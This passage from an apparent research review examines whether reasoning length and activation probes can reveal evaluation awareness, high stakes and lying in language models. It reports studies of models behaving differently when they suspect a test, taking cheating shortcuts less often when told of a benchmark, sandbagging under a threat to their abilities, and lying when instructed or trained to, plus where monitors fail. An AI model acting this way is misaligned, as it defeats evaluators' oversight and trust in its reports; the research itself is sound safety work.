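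Heidari and colleagues compared the two measures in six models. At the best layer, their probes separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the grader's score for remarks never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better. Remarks were rare, which limits how high such a correlation can go, but their rarity doesn't explain why a random direction did better than the probe. Steering along the probe's direction still made the models write about tests more often. A strong push along this direction therefore seems able to produce such remarks, even though its ordinary level doesn't predict them.

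#### Does awareness grow with size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. This distance grew with model size along a power law, meaning that each doubling of size multiplied the distance by the same factor. They proposed using this trend to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend and whose training data might have included some of the test material.

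In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) argues that such scores depend mostly on the wording researchers choose when they build the probe. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put each pair around the same task text. For each pair, he measured the correlation between score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A researcher who used only one pair could have concluded that awareness rises with size or that it falls, depending on the pair.

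With only four models, extreme correlations can easily arise by chance, so Noël split the scoring prompts in half and found that each wording produced much the same trend in both halves. In two more model families, one with six sizes and one with four, the wording again changed the sign of the correlation. Two probe directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. In the Qwen2.5 data, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the score.

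Noël also found a problem in the 400 benchmark prompts that Nguyen, Chaudhary and their colleagues had all used for scoring. The "test" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "real" ones are requests from users. A simple classifier that only counts words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993, largely from words like "choices" in the test prompts and "write" in the real ones. Nguyen and colleagues had ruled out prompt length as an explanation, but not vocabulary. When Noël took a probe from another published study and scrambled the labels used to define its direction, the scrambled versions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

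The scaling result survives the one correction Noël could apply. Picking the best of many layers inflates every score somewhat, and after he subtracted that inflation, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. He could not repeat the label scrambling on those 15 models, so the trend might still come from the prompts. His critique concerns one way of measuring whether models represent being tested, and it leaves open whether they do. Noël thinks this method would become reliable enough to compare models if researchers averaged over nine or ten wordings.

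The vocabulary problem is more serious for monitoring. If a probe responds to the multiple-choice format, a study that used it to label answers would compare the length of reasoning on multiple-choice questions with the length on open requests. Those lengths would probably differ even if the model suspected nothing.

### Training a model to give itself away

Another approach is to train a model to do something harmless and visible whenever it believes it is being tested. Tim Hua and colleagues trained an open-weight Nvidia model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B, on invented documents about its situation. According to these documents, evaluators like Python code with type hints, while ordinary users prefer code without them. Type hints are optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds, and they normally don't change what the program does.

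A researcher at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave this model coding problems with prompts that stated outright whether it was being evaluated or in real use. These are the shares of answers with type hints:

| | Prompt announces an evaluation | Prompt announces real use |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11–12% | 11–12% |
| Trained model, with reasoning | about 70% | 12% |
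| Trained model, told not to reason | about 25% | 11% |

In the second row, nearly all the extra type hints came with a remark about the evaluation in the chain of thought, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have caught almost all of these cases. In the third row, the remarks almost vanished, but much of the effect remained. The 14-point gap measures awareness of the evaluation that the model acted on without writing it down.

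The researcher then took responses whose reasoning mentioned the evaluation and had the model try again, up to 20 times, until the reasoning no longer mentioned it. About half of the new responses still had type hints, compared with the usual 10% or so. That is a higher rate than when the model was told not to reason at all. The chain of thought probably still carried the influence through different wording, for instance by discussing professional coding standards. This supports the second explanation of the deletion experiments above, in which the model's suspicion remains after the remark is removed.

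Type hints appear in the final answer, so a researcher could use them as labels when comparing reasoning lengths, and they would be decent ones. If half of all prompts announced an evaluation, 85% of the answers with type hints and 25% of the answers without them would come from those prompts. By the formula above, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear to have an AUROC of 0.68, provided the hints don't depend on reasoning length.

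UK AISI's experiment was small and quick, and its prompts stated openly that the model was being evaluated. The clues in real tests are subtler. Slightly different prompts made the effect much weaker, and three versions of the model with more elaborate training used the marker less reliably. Training on documents about evaluators might also have made the model more likely to mention them. The main limitation is that the method only works on a model altered for the purpose, so it can't label the answers of an ordinary commercial model.

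### What developers report about recent models

Anthropic has published figures that set awareness in a model's text beside awareness in its activations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has a section on measuring unverbalised awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, gives the results for single turns in Anthropic's automated behavioural tests:

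| | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model's activations showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 6.8% of turns, and its text mentioned the suspicion in 1.1%. Only 0.3% of turns had both. The text therefore mentioned the suspicion in only about 4% of the turns with internal signs, and most turns with a written remark had no clear internal sign. Neither measure is complete enough to check the other against. Internal signs appeared in about 29% of whole transcripts, which can each contain many turns.

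Later models have not become less aware of being tested. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised this awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

In November 2026 Anthropic published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 on a stricter scale. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These numbers aren't comparable with the 29% for Mythos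 Preview, which also counts awareness that had no effect.

cheema objects that the card offers almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. One small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released at the same time, suggests that the change can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put the model in an environment that tempts it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs. With one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it did so in 7%. The same line had barely moved the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single environment and calls it very tentative. A comparison like this needs no access to reasoning or activations, so any customer could run it. It reveals how much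 a model reacts to being told about a test, though, and gives no label for the runs in which nobody told it anything.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a broader category, "verbalized metagaming", which covers reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade or reward the model. A model can reason this way without thinking that its situation is artificial. OpenAI has also warned that such reasoning may not stay legible in the chain of thought as training continues.

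For the same model, Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. If Apollo counted remarks, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a higher effort setting could raise the rate without making the model more suspicious, because longer reasoning has more room for a remark.

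## Does a model think longer when it suspects a test or sees high stakes?

Researchers can avoid some of the labelling problems by changing the prompt instead of sorting the answers. They give a model the same task with and without cues that suggest a test, and compare how much it writes. The comparison isolates the effect of suspicion only if the cues change nothing else about the request.

### Test-like prompts

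*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. Most of them paired a test-like prompt with an everyday one. In the arithmetic experiment, the test-like prompt had exam-style headings and asked for worked steps, while the everyday prompt was casual and asked only for the answer. Another experiment added a warning that someone would review the model's reasoning, and another put the exam headings in Urdu. A further experiment offered praise for caution in one prompt and for confidence in the other. The researchers ran each prompt 19 to 50 times at each of two effort levels, medium and high.

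The table shows how much longer the text was, in characters, and how accuracy changed, in percentage points. The first figure in each pair is for medium effort and the second for high.

| Comparison | Runs per combination | Extra characters | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, exam style against casual | 50 | +363, +296 | +2, +12 |
| Reasoning "will be reviewed" against a brief answer | 24 | +1,296, +1,111 | −4, +8 |
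| Urdu exam headings against casual English | 24 | +493, +145 | +8, −13 |
| Praise for caution against praise for confidence | 24 | +547, +546 | 0, +13 |
| Exactly three citations against up to three or none | 20 | +136, +3 | graded by different rules |

In the arithmetic experiment, the exam-style prompt lengthened the text by 41% at both effort levels. Accuracy changed little, since a 13-point change in 24 runs is three answers and the 12-point gain on arithmetic is six answers out of 50. Across problems, the change in text length correlated only weakly with the change in accuracy (0.07 at medium effort and 0.27 at high effort).

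The instructions explain the extra text at least as well as evaluation awareness, which is the explanation Ahmed and colleagues give. The arithmetic prompts asked for steps in one case and a bare answer in the other. The contrast was even sharper in the experiment with the largest effect, where one prompt told the model to show its steps and the other told it to give only the final answer, "as briefly as possible". Even a model with no concept of testing would write more in response to the first prompt.

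In the sixth experiment, on repairing short pieces of code, both prompts required the same output format, a single marked block of code. The everyday prompt produced longer output because the model more often added explanations outside the block. We would expect this result if the requests for steps caused the extra length in the other experiments. However, the evidence is weak, with only 19 runs per combination, and it concerns the length of the output, not of the reasoning.

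Nobody checked whether GPT-OSS-20B took the test-like prompts for tests. The paper's "Evaluation Awareness Index" averages three changes in the responses between the prompts: extra length, extra hedging and fewer bare answers. A longer response raises the score by definition, so the score can't show that awareness made the response longer.

The paper is also unclear about which text the researchers counted. Some tables refer to hidden reasoning, but the appendix defines the measure as the length of the visible steps. A monitor that sees only reasoning tokens could detect the effect only if it appears in the hidden reasoning.

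### Praise for caution

The caution experiment avoids one of these problems because neither prompt asked for worked steps. The model answered the same arithmetic and date questions under both prompts. Every response to the caution prompt was only a number, so the roughly 550 extra characters were probably reasoning that came before the answer. This result is therefore the most relevant of the six for a monitor.

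It has a similar flaw, though, because the confidence prompt praised concise answers as well as confident ones, which amounts to asking for brevity, while the caution prompt encouraged care. Both prompts also told the model that someone would judge its response, so comparing them doesn't contrast a test with ordinary use. The result shows that a remark about what earns praise can change length substantially. An operator who writes "accuracy matters more than speed here" in a system prompt might cause the same change in every conversation, with no hidden belief involved.

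Longer reasoning could also make a model more likely to suspect a test, which would produce the same correlation between suspicion and length. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three models on 240 prompts, half of them written in the style of research tests. A system prompt told every model that it was helping a real user. The reasoning versions showed more evaluation awareness in all three pairs, by 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points. They picked up on clues such as an "unusually structured specification", which the other versions explained away as realistic. The two versions of a model also differ in training, so the amount of reasoning may not explain the whole gap. But if reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a test, a hard problem could lengthen the reasoning, which could then lead to suspicion.

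### Intending to underperform

A model that suspects a test might also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) provoked this by adding a document to the task files. The document warned that a high score would lead the developers to remove the model's abilities. A second model rewrote the warning up to ten times to make it more persuasive. The most effective version cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on simple arithmetic from 97.8% to 4.0%.

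Models often wrote that they would answer wrongly and then gave the right answer. Chaudhary wanted to know whether a long chain of thought made this more likely, perhaps because the correct working led the model to the correct answer. The analysis covers questions that the model answered correctly without the persuasive warning, but where its reasoning showed an intention to fail when the warning was included. The table gives the average chain-of-thought length in words.

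| Model and task | Intention carried out | Intention not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, arithmetic | 260 | 259 |
| GPT-4o-mini, word problems | 303 | 279 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science questions | 342 | 330 |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 343 | 365 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 465 | 474 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, word problems | 448 | 463 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, science questions | 478 | 427 |

Llama always carried out its plan to underperform on programming, so there is no comparison to make there. Three of the seven differences are statistically significant. In two of them (GPT-4o-mini's word problems and Llama's science questions), the chains were longer when the model did fail on purpose, and in the third (Llama's word problems) they were shorter. Chain length therefore does little to help a monitor predict whether a model will act on a plan to underperform.

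The analysis can't show whether having the plan changes chain-of-thought length, because the model had the plan in both columns and there is no comparison with runs in which it meant to do well. Chaudhary collected chains of thought for the same questions under a milder document, which said the model would lose its abilities if it scored *low*. But the two documents differ in length and tone as well as in the threat they describe, so the cause of any difference in chain-of-thought length would still be uncertain. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B also aren't reasoning models, so the results may not carry over to models that set their own effort.

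### Direct tests of stakes

Two studies from 2026 varied the stated importance of a task and counted reasoning tokens. Neither found that models generally reason longer when more depends on the answer.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, one token budget covered the whole exam, and the prompt told the model to maximise its total score. The researchers split the chain of thought at the question numbers to estimate how many tokens the model used on each question. The rank correlation between points and tokens averaged 0.00 in exams with 5 questions, 0.04 in those with 10 and 0.11 in those with 20.

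A question's position mattered much more, with later questions getting fewer tokens (a correlation of −0.48 in the longest exams). The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of budget. When told to plan their budget, they spread their tokens more evenly but did not shift them toward the questions worth more points. This fits the earlier suggestion that training may not teach a model to adjust its effort to the stakes. But exam points are a weak stand-in for real stakes, and a model that adjusts its effort to a risk of injury might still ignore the difference between 3 points and 12.

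In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), models played a manager who assigns projects either to an employee or to an AI system. For each of 315 projects, the prompt stated which of the two would be more accurate and how much the employee would enjoy the work. The researchers then labelled the same projects as low, medium or high stakes for the organisation and sampled each model 40 times per project and label. They could see token counts for ten reasoning models. Nine of these used fewer reasoning tokens at high stakes than at low stakes, while Gemini 4 used more.

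The label probably made the decision easier. All ten models reasoned longer when accuracy and enjoyment favoured different choices, and raising the stakes largely settles that conflict in favour of accuracy. At high stakes, 5 of the 21 models in the full study never chose enjoyment over accuracy. Looking only at projects where the same choice is better on both counts could separate the effect of stakes from that of difficulty. The token analysis was exploratory, and with 315 matched projects even a small difference would be statistically significant.

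Even so, a monitor that flagged long reasoning as a sign of high stakes would have been wrong for most of these models. High stakes might shorten reasoning when they settle a dilemma and lengthen it when they give the model more risks to consider.

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) held the difficulty of the decision nearly constant. They had models apply fixed rules in lending, medical triage and grade appeals. In one case, an applicant's credit score was 672 and the required score was 680. The prompt also included either a distressing story about losing a home or a neutral passage of about the same length, such as one about a botanical garden. Neither text affects the correct decision. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,938 words of reasoning on average with emotional stories and 1,771 with neutral passages. OpenAI's o3-mini used 572 reasoning tokens with emotional stories and 542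 with neutral passages.

These gaps are 0.18 and 0.11 standard deviations, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.55 and 0.53. Each model had 360 runs, and if these were split evenly between the two kinds of story, neither gap is clearly distinguishable from chance. The study also varies emotion more than stakes, since the loan matters equally to the applicant in both versions. DeepSeek-R1 always mentioned the emotional story in its reasoning and dismissed it as irrelevant, which itself adds some words.

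### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A provider can look for signs of high stakes in the network's activations instead of inferring them from effort. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines a high-stakes interaction as one where the text indicates that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. The researchers had GPT-4o write messages about high-stakes and low-stakes situations, such as a dangerous building site and an argument about where to have dinner, and then rate the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. They discarded messages with middle ratings. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily, to guard against the vocabulary problem that affected the test-awareness probes.

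McKenzie and colleagues trained several kinds of probe to detect high-stakes cases from activations in one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, then tested them on other material, including medical notes, tool use and mental-health conversations. The best kind takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a conversation, with weights learned in training. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. But the probe needed about a millionth of the computation, because the model had already produced the activations. They suggest using it as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more computation.

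Later work suggests that such probes are fairly easy to build. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC of high-stakes probes by only a few hundredths. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes retraining high-stakes probes on part of the original data without formatting tokens, which made up 53% of a training example and were the same in both classes.

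The labels for these probes are GPT-4o's ratings of the text, so a high score means that the conversation resembles others about serious matters, not that the model treats the matter as serious or puts more effort into it. The original results also can't show whether high scores go with long reasoning, because Llama-3.3-70B isn't a reasoning model. Someone could check this by running a probe on a reasoning model and counting its reasoning tokens in the same conversations. But difficulty could also explain longer reasoning, since questions about medicine and building safety may be harder than questions about dinner.

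### What would a clean test look like?

None of these studies meets all four conditions: the tasks are identical, the cue changes only what the model believes about being tested or about the stakes, the prompt doesn't ask the model to be careful, and an independent check shows that the belief changed. An experiment that meets all four would be fairly cheap to run on an open-weight reasoning model.

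The tasks should have one correct answer and a fixed output format, so that the cue doesn't change what counts as a good response. To vary the stakes, the model might be given the same column of figures to add up, with a note that the total is for either a practice worksheet or a patient's infusion pump. To vary suspicion, the paired web addresses that Abdelnabi and Salem used are a good example to follow. In one pair, the request mentions a forum at either truehealthvoices.org or healthlab.mockplatform.example, and neither version mentions steps, review or praise. Their requests were harmful, though, and harmless ones would avoid confusing the effect of suspicion with deliberation about whether to refuse.

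The two cues must be equally long and appear in the same place, because extra text shortens reasoning on its own. Rodionov and colleagues found this effect even when they prompted models to continue. After they added "Wait, let's check everything again" near the end of a chain of thought, the models rechecked more briefly if the context contained irrelevant text. A separate group of runs should explicitly ask the model to be careful. If even that request didn't change the token count, a null result for the other cues would mean little.

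The check on what the model believes about its situation should not depend on how much it writes. One option is to read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Abdelnabi and Salem tried this on QwQ-32B, and their probe was correct about 71% of the time, well below its accuracy on passages that discussed a test. Another option is to ask the model about its situation in separate runs, so that the question can't affect the reasoning being measured.

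The check matters because a cue can be weaker than it looks. Of the QwQ-32B passages that a judge marked as aware of a test, 57% came from prompts with fake addresses and 43% from prompts with realistic ones. The main comparison should still be between the two cues rather than between runs judged aware and unaware. Responses that carried out the harmful request accounted for 39% of the passages judged unaware and 16% of those judged aware, and carrying out a request may take a different amount of reasoning from refusing it.

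Reasoning lengths are skewed, with a few very long runs, so it is better to compare their logarithms. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed with each cue is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *D*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of log length and *D* is the difference in average log length. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the cue lengthens reasoning by 10%, so that *D* is ln(1.1), or 0.095. Then *n* is about 430. With 24 runs per cue, as in several of the GPT-OSS-20B experiments, only a change of about 50% would have the same chance of detection.

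Comparing runs on the same task would require fewer runs, because differences between tasks would no longer add to the variation. If only the 29% run-to-run variation described earlier remained, about 145 runs per cue would be enough, provided the cue had much the same effect on every task. If a weak cue changed the model's belief in only 40% of runs, the average effect would shrink to 40% of its size, and the original requirement of 430 runs would rise to about 2,700.

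Researchers should also count the tokens again after removing any sentences about the test itself. If a model writes "this might be an evaluation" and then works as usual, its chain of thought is longer only because of that remark, which a text monitor would catch anyway.

Even if the experiment found a 10% increase in reasoning length, single cases would still be very hard to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in log length, the AUROC would be only 0.55. To reach 0.95, suspicion or high stakes would have to make the reasoning about 3.2 times as long.

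## Does lying take a model more reasoning than telling the truth?

Of the forbidden acts a model might consider, lying has the clearest reason to take extra effort. The reason comes from research on people.

### Slow lies in people

*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 computerised studies with 3,307 participants in total. In a common version of the task, people answer simple questions by pressing a key, and the colour of the text tells them whether to lie. Lies took 115 milliseconds longer on average than truthful answers. Corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the gap was 1.05 standard deviations.

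The usual explanation is that a liar has to retrieve the truth, hold it back and say something else instead. In one experiment that Suchotzki and colleagues describe, people moved a game controller towards a true or false answer, and when they lied, their arms first veered towards the true answer. In *Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013), people named the colour of a square or lied about it. Lying slowed them more when they had more than one false colour to choose from, and when the experimenters ordered the lie rather than letting them choose to tell it.

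The gap of 1.05 standard deviations overstates how easy lies are to spot. Suchotzki and colleagues divided the average lie–truth difference by the spread of that difference across people. That spread is much smaller than the spread of response times, because people who are slow to lie also tend to be slow to tell the truth (a correlation of 0.88 in most of the tasks). If the differences follow a bell curve, about 85% of people are slower on average when they lie. But much of the signal comes from knowing how fast the same person tells the truth. If one person's average time for lies were compared with another person's average time for truths, the gap would shrink to about 0.51 standard deviations, and the AUROC would be only 0.64.

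In the response-time version of the concealed information test, a suspect denies recognising a series of items, a few of which come from the crime, and the examiner checks whether the suspect takes longer to deny those few than the rest. Suchotzki and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.82 for this version, from laboratory studies with 981 participants. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* describes a mock crime in which such a test identified 89% of the guilty participants.

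Lying slows people down much less in conversation. Two earlier reviews, mostly of interviews, put the gap in response time at 0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations, and a third, cited in *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech*, put it at 0.18. In *Lie to my face*, people who lied to a partner about half the time began speaking after 1.87 seconds when lying and 1.89 seconds when telling the truth. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) found that people answered faster on the questions they had to lie about. People can also beat the test. In 17 studies where experimenters explained how it worked or how to cheat it, the gap fell to 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

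### The same comparison in models

Morales and colleagues tested whether reasoning tokens behave like human response times. They gave a model 210 questions, each with four possible answers. Some questions gave the model a rule to apply, some asked what most people think, and some asked what a person ought to do. A system prompt told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care whether the answer is true. The researchers expected the bullshitter role to need the least reasoning, since someone indifferent to the truth doesn't need to work it out.

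When told to tell the truth, the models gave correct answers at least 99.9% of the time. When told to lie, they gave wrong answers 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers left the exceptions out of the analysis. The table compares geometric means of reasoning length, which are less distorted by very long runs than ordinary averages are.

| | Gemma-4-e4b | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen-3.5-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
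| Tokens for truth, compared with lying | 10.3% fewer | 50.9% fewer | 68.0% fewer |
| Tokens for truth, compared with disregard for truth | 9.4% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 75.3% fewer |
| Correct answers under disregard for truth | 11.9% | 76.1% | 41.2% |

In other words, a lie took Qwen about three times as many tokens as the truth, GPT-OSS twice as many, and Gemma 11% more.

Gemma answered without reasoning on 28.4% of truthful trials, 5.8% of lying trials and 8.2% of trials with the indifferent role. The 10.3% figure covers only the responses that contained reasoning, so it understates how much the instruction to lie changed Gemma's effort.

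Gemma used 22.7% more tokens to lie than to tell the truth on questions about applying a rule, but showed no clear difference on questions about what most people think. GPT-OSS wrote about twice as much when lying as when telling the truth, whatever the type of question. Its ratio of lie length to truth length was highest on questions with no moral content (2.29, against 1.92 to 2.10 on the moral topics), so moral subject matter doesn't explain the effect.

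### What were the extra tokens for?

Some of the reasoning closely matches the human account. In one example, GPT-OSS identified D as the correct answer, noted that a liar must not give it, and picked A from the other three options. To answer truthfully, it would have needed only the first step.

A model that lies also uses tokens to choose among the three wrong answers. Gemma sometimes ranked them to find the best lie, and Qwen considered which would sound most plausible. Because each question has one true answer and three false ones, lying would take more tokens even if withholding the truth took none. Williams and colleagues found this effect in people, and true-or-false questions would remove it.

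The models also used tokens to work out what the role required. Some of Qwen's reasoning was about whether a liar should pick the false option or whether the role applied only to how it talked. Gemma sometimes ended by checking that its answer was false enough for a liar. The truth-teller role raises few such questions because it is close to what the models do anyway.

Finally, the instruction to lie conflicts with the models' training to be honest. Qwen's reasoning sometimes included speculation about whether the instruction was a test of its safety guidelines. On those trials, part of the extra length reflects this suspicion rather than the lying, so the count mixes two hidden states that a monitor would want to tell apart.

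Morales and colleagues drew these examples from the chains of thought without counting how common each kind was, so they can't tell how much of the increase in tokens each explanation accounts for. Their indifferent role does help narrow the explanations, though. In that role, Gemma and GPT-OSS used about as many tokens as when lying, and Qwen used 29.4% more. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-OSS, which answered correctly about three quarters of the time in this role, yet reasoned for as long as it did when nearly every answer was a lie. A long chain of thought from GPT-OSS is therefore weak evidence that its answer is false.

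The indifferent role was a flawed control, because the prompt also told the model to think carefully, and GPT-OSS detected the contradiction. A better control would be an honest task such as always giving the letter after the correct one. The model would still have to find the right answer and replace it, but without deceiving anyone. If that took as many tokens as lying, the extra tokens measured in the study would be explained by answering indirectly.

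### Deciding whether to lie

In the token-spike study, the decision to lie came from the system prompt. When a model has to choose whether to lie, more reasoning can go with more honesty. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommended either the honest or the deceptive option, immediately or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

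Models recommended honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning first made them more likely to do so, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect. Deceptive recommendations were also less stable. Rewording a dilemma or sampling a new answer changed deceptive recommendations to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

The researchers set the amount of reasoning, so the results don't show that a model reasons longer before an honest answer when it chooses how much to reason. But if the pattern holds in that case, a monitor that flagged long reasoning would flag honest advice more often than deceptive advice. Reading the reasoning would not have helped much either. A second model used it to correctly predict about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is close to guessing.

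The two studies are compatible if deciding to lie and composing the lie are separate stages, a distinction that Suchotzki and colleagues draw for people. Extra reasoning might lead a model to decide against lying, while a model that has already decided to lie still needs extra tokens to compose the lie. A monitor that measures only the total number of tokens can't show how many the model used for each stage.

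### From averages to single answers

How well the token count would identify one lie depends on how much reasoning length varies for other reasons. A rough conversion is possible. If truthful answers use a share *f* fewer tokens than lies, the gap in log length is

*D* = −ln(1 − *f*)

which gives 0.11 for Gemma, 0.71 for GPT-OSS and 1.14 for Qwen. With *s* as the standard deviation of log length, the earlier formula for two bell curves becomes

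AUROC = Φ(*D* / (*s*√2))

The table applies this to three illustrative spreads. The smallest is close to the 29% run-to-run variation described earlier, and represents the case where the normal length for the exact question is available to the monitor. The middle one might suit a set of similar questions. The largest, where one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7, might suit a mixed stream of requests.

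| Spread of log length | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Gemma's figures improve if the detector counts an answer without reasoning as zero tokens. In about 27% of pairs, the lie has reasoning and the truthful answer has none, so the lie counts as having the longer reasoning. At the middle spread, this raises the AUROC from 0.56 to about 0.65. Whether Gemma reasoned at all is therefore a better clue to lying than how long it reasoned.

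These are estimates from averages, and the real distributions aren't bell curves. Qwen's has two peaks, a lower one mostly from truthful answers and a higher one from the other two roles. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could calculate the actual AUROC for each model.

The table also compares only lies with truths. If the monitor had to distinguish lies from answers given with no regard for truth, the AUROC at the middle spread would be about 0.5 for Gemma and GPT-OSS. It would be 0.36 for Qwen, because Qwen's lies were shorter than those answers.

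### Why this is the easiest case

The models knew the answers to these questions, so telling the truth was quick and any extra steps stood out. If lying always added 150 tokens, it would double the length of an honest answer that takes 150 tokens, and with a spread of 0.5 the AUROC would be 0.84. On a problem that takes 3,000 tokens, the same lie would add only 5%, and the AUROC would be 0.53. Similarly, *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018), which combined earlier experiments, found that giving people something else to think about shrank the time gap between lying and telling the truth, because it slowed the truthful answers.

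A monitor that had truthful answers to the same questions, as this study did, would hardly need to count tokens, because it could compare the model's answers with them. The count would be most useful when nobody knows the truth. The monitor would then have to estimate from other questions how many tokens an honest answer would take, as in the lower rows of the table.

The models were also told to lie. In people, the extra time that lying takes is greater when they are told to lie than when they choose to. A model that lies for its own reasons has no strange role to interpret, and if its training has made lying normal, it might also have no conflict with honesty training.

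### Lies that nobody asked for

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple games for points. In the main game, the model and another player each choose A or B. The model earns 20 points if the choices match, and the other player earns 20 if they differ. The model chooses first, in secret, and then sends the other player a message. If it has chosen A, it gains by claiming to have chosen B. The prompt says nothing about deception, but every model misrepresented its choice at least sometimes.

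All four reasoning models (both GPT-OSS models, Magistral Small and a Qwen3 model) wrote significantly longer chains of thought on trials where they misrepresented their choice. This is the most direct evidence that the effect extends beyond lies that models are told to tell. When Taylor and Bergen searched the same reasoning for words such as "mislead" and "trick", they got mixed results after adjusting for length.

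The finding has weaknesses. Taylor and Bergen had not planned the analysis in advance, and they report no accuracy for single trials. The models also lied more in the competitive game than in one where every outcome was worth zero points. A competitive game probably takes more thought whether or not the player lies, so a comparison across games could show longer reasoning before lies even if lying required no extra reasoning. Comparing honest and dishonest messages within the same game would show whether it does. A misleading message in a game like this is also closer to a bluff in poker than to deceiving a user.

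### Models trained to lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a test closer to what safety researchers fear. They trained 13 reasoning models to hide something. One kind believes the user is a woman and uses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions written in English and denies doing so.

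None of the four lie detectors the researchers tried uses reasoning length, but the results suggest that a method developed on lies told under instruction may fail on models trained to lie. A detector based on the probabilities of yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 when prompts told the models to lie. On the trained liars it scored 0.50, the same as guessing. Two probes fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained liars, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

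Their models could be used to test whether lying takes longer reasoning. Each hidden behaviour has matched control questions, so a researcher could compare how long a model reasons when asked whether it knows the user's gender, which it lies about, and when asked about hair colour, which it has no reason to lie about. The test would probably overstate how well reasoning length reveals lying, because these models learned from reasoning that states the secret and the plan to deny it. A model that had learned to deny the secret automatically might use no extra tokens.

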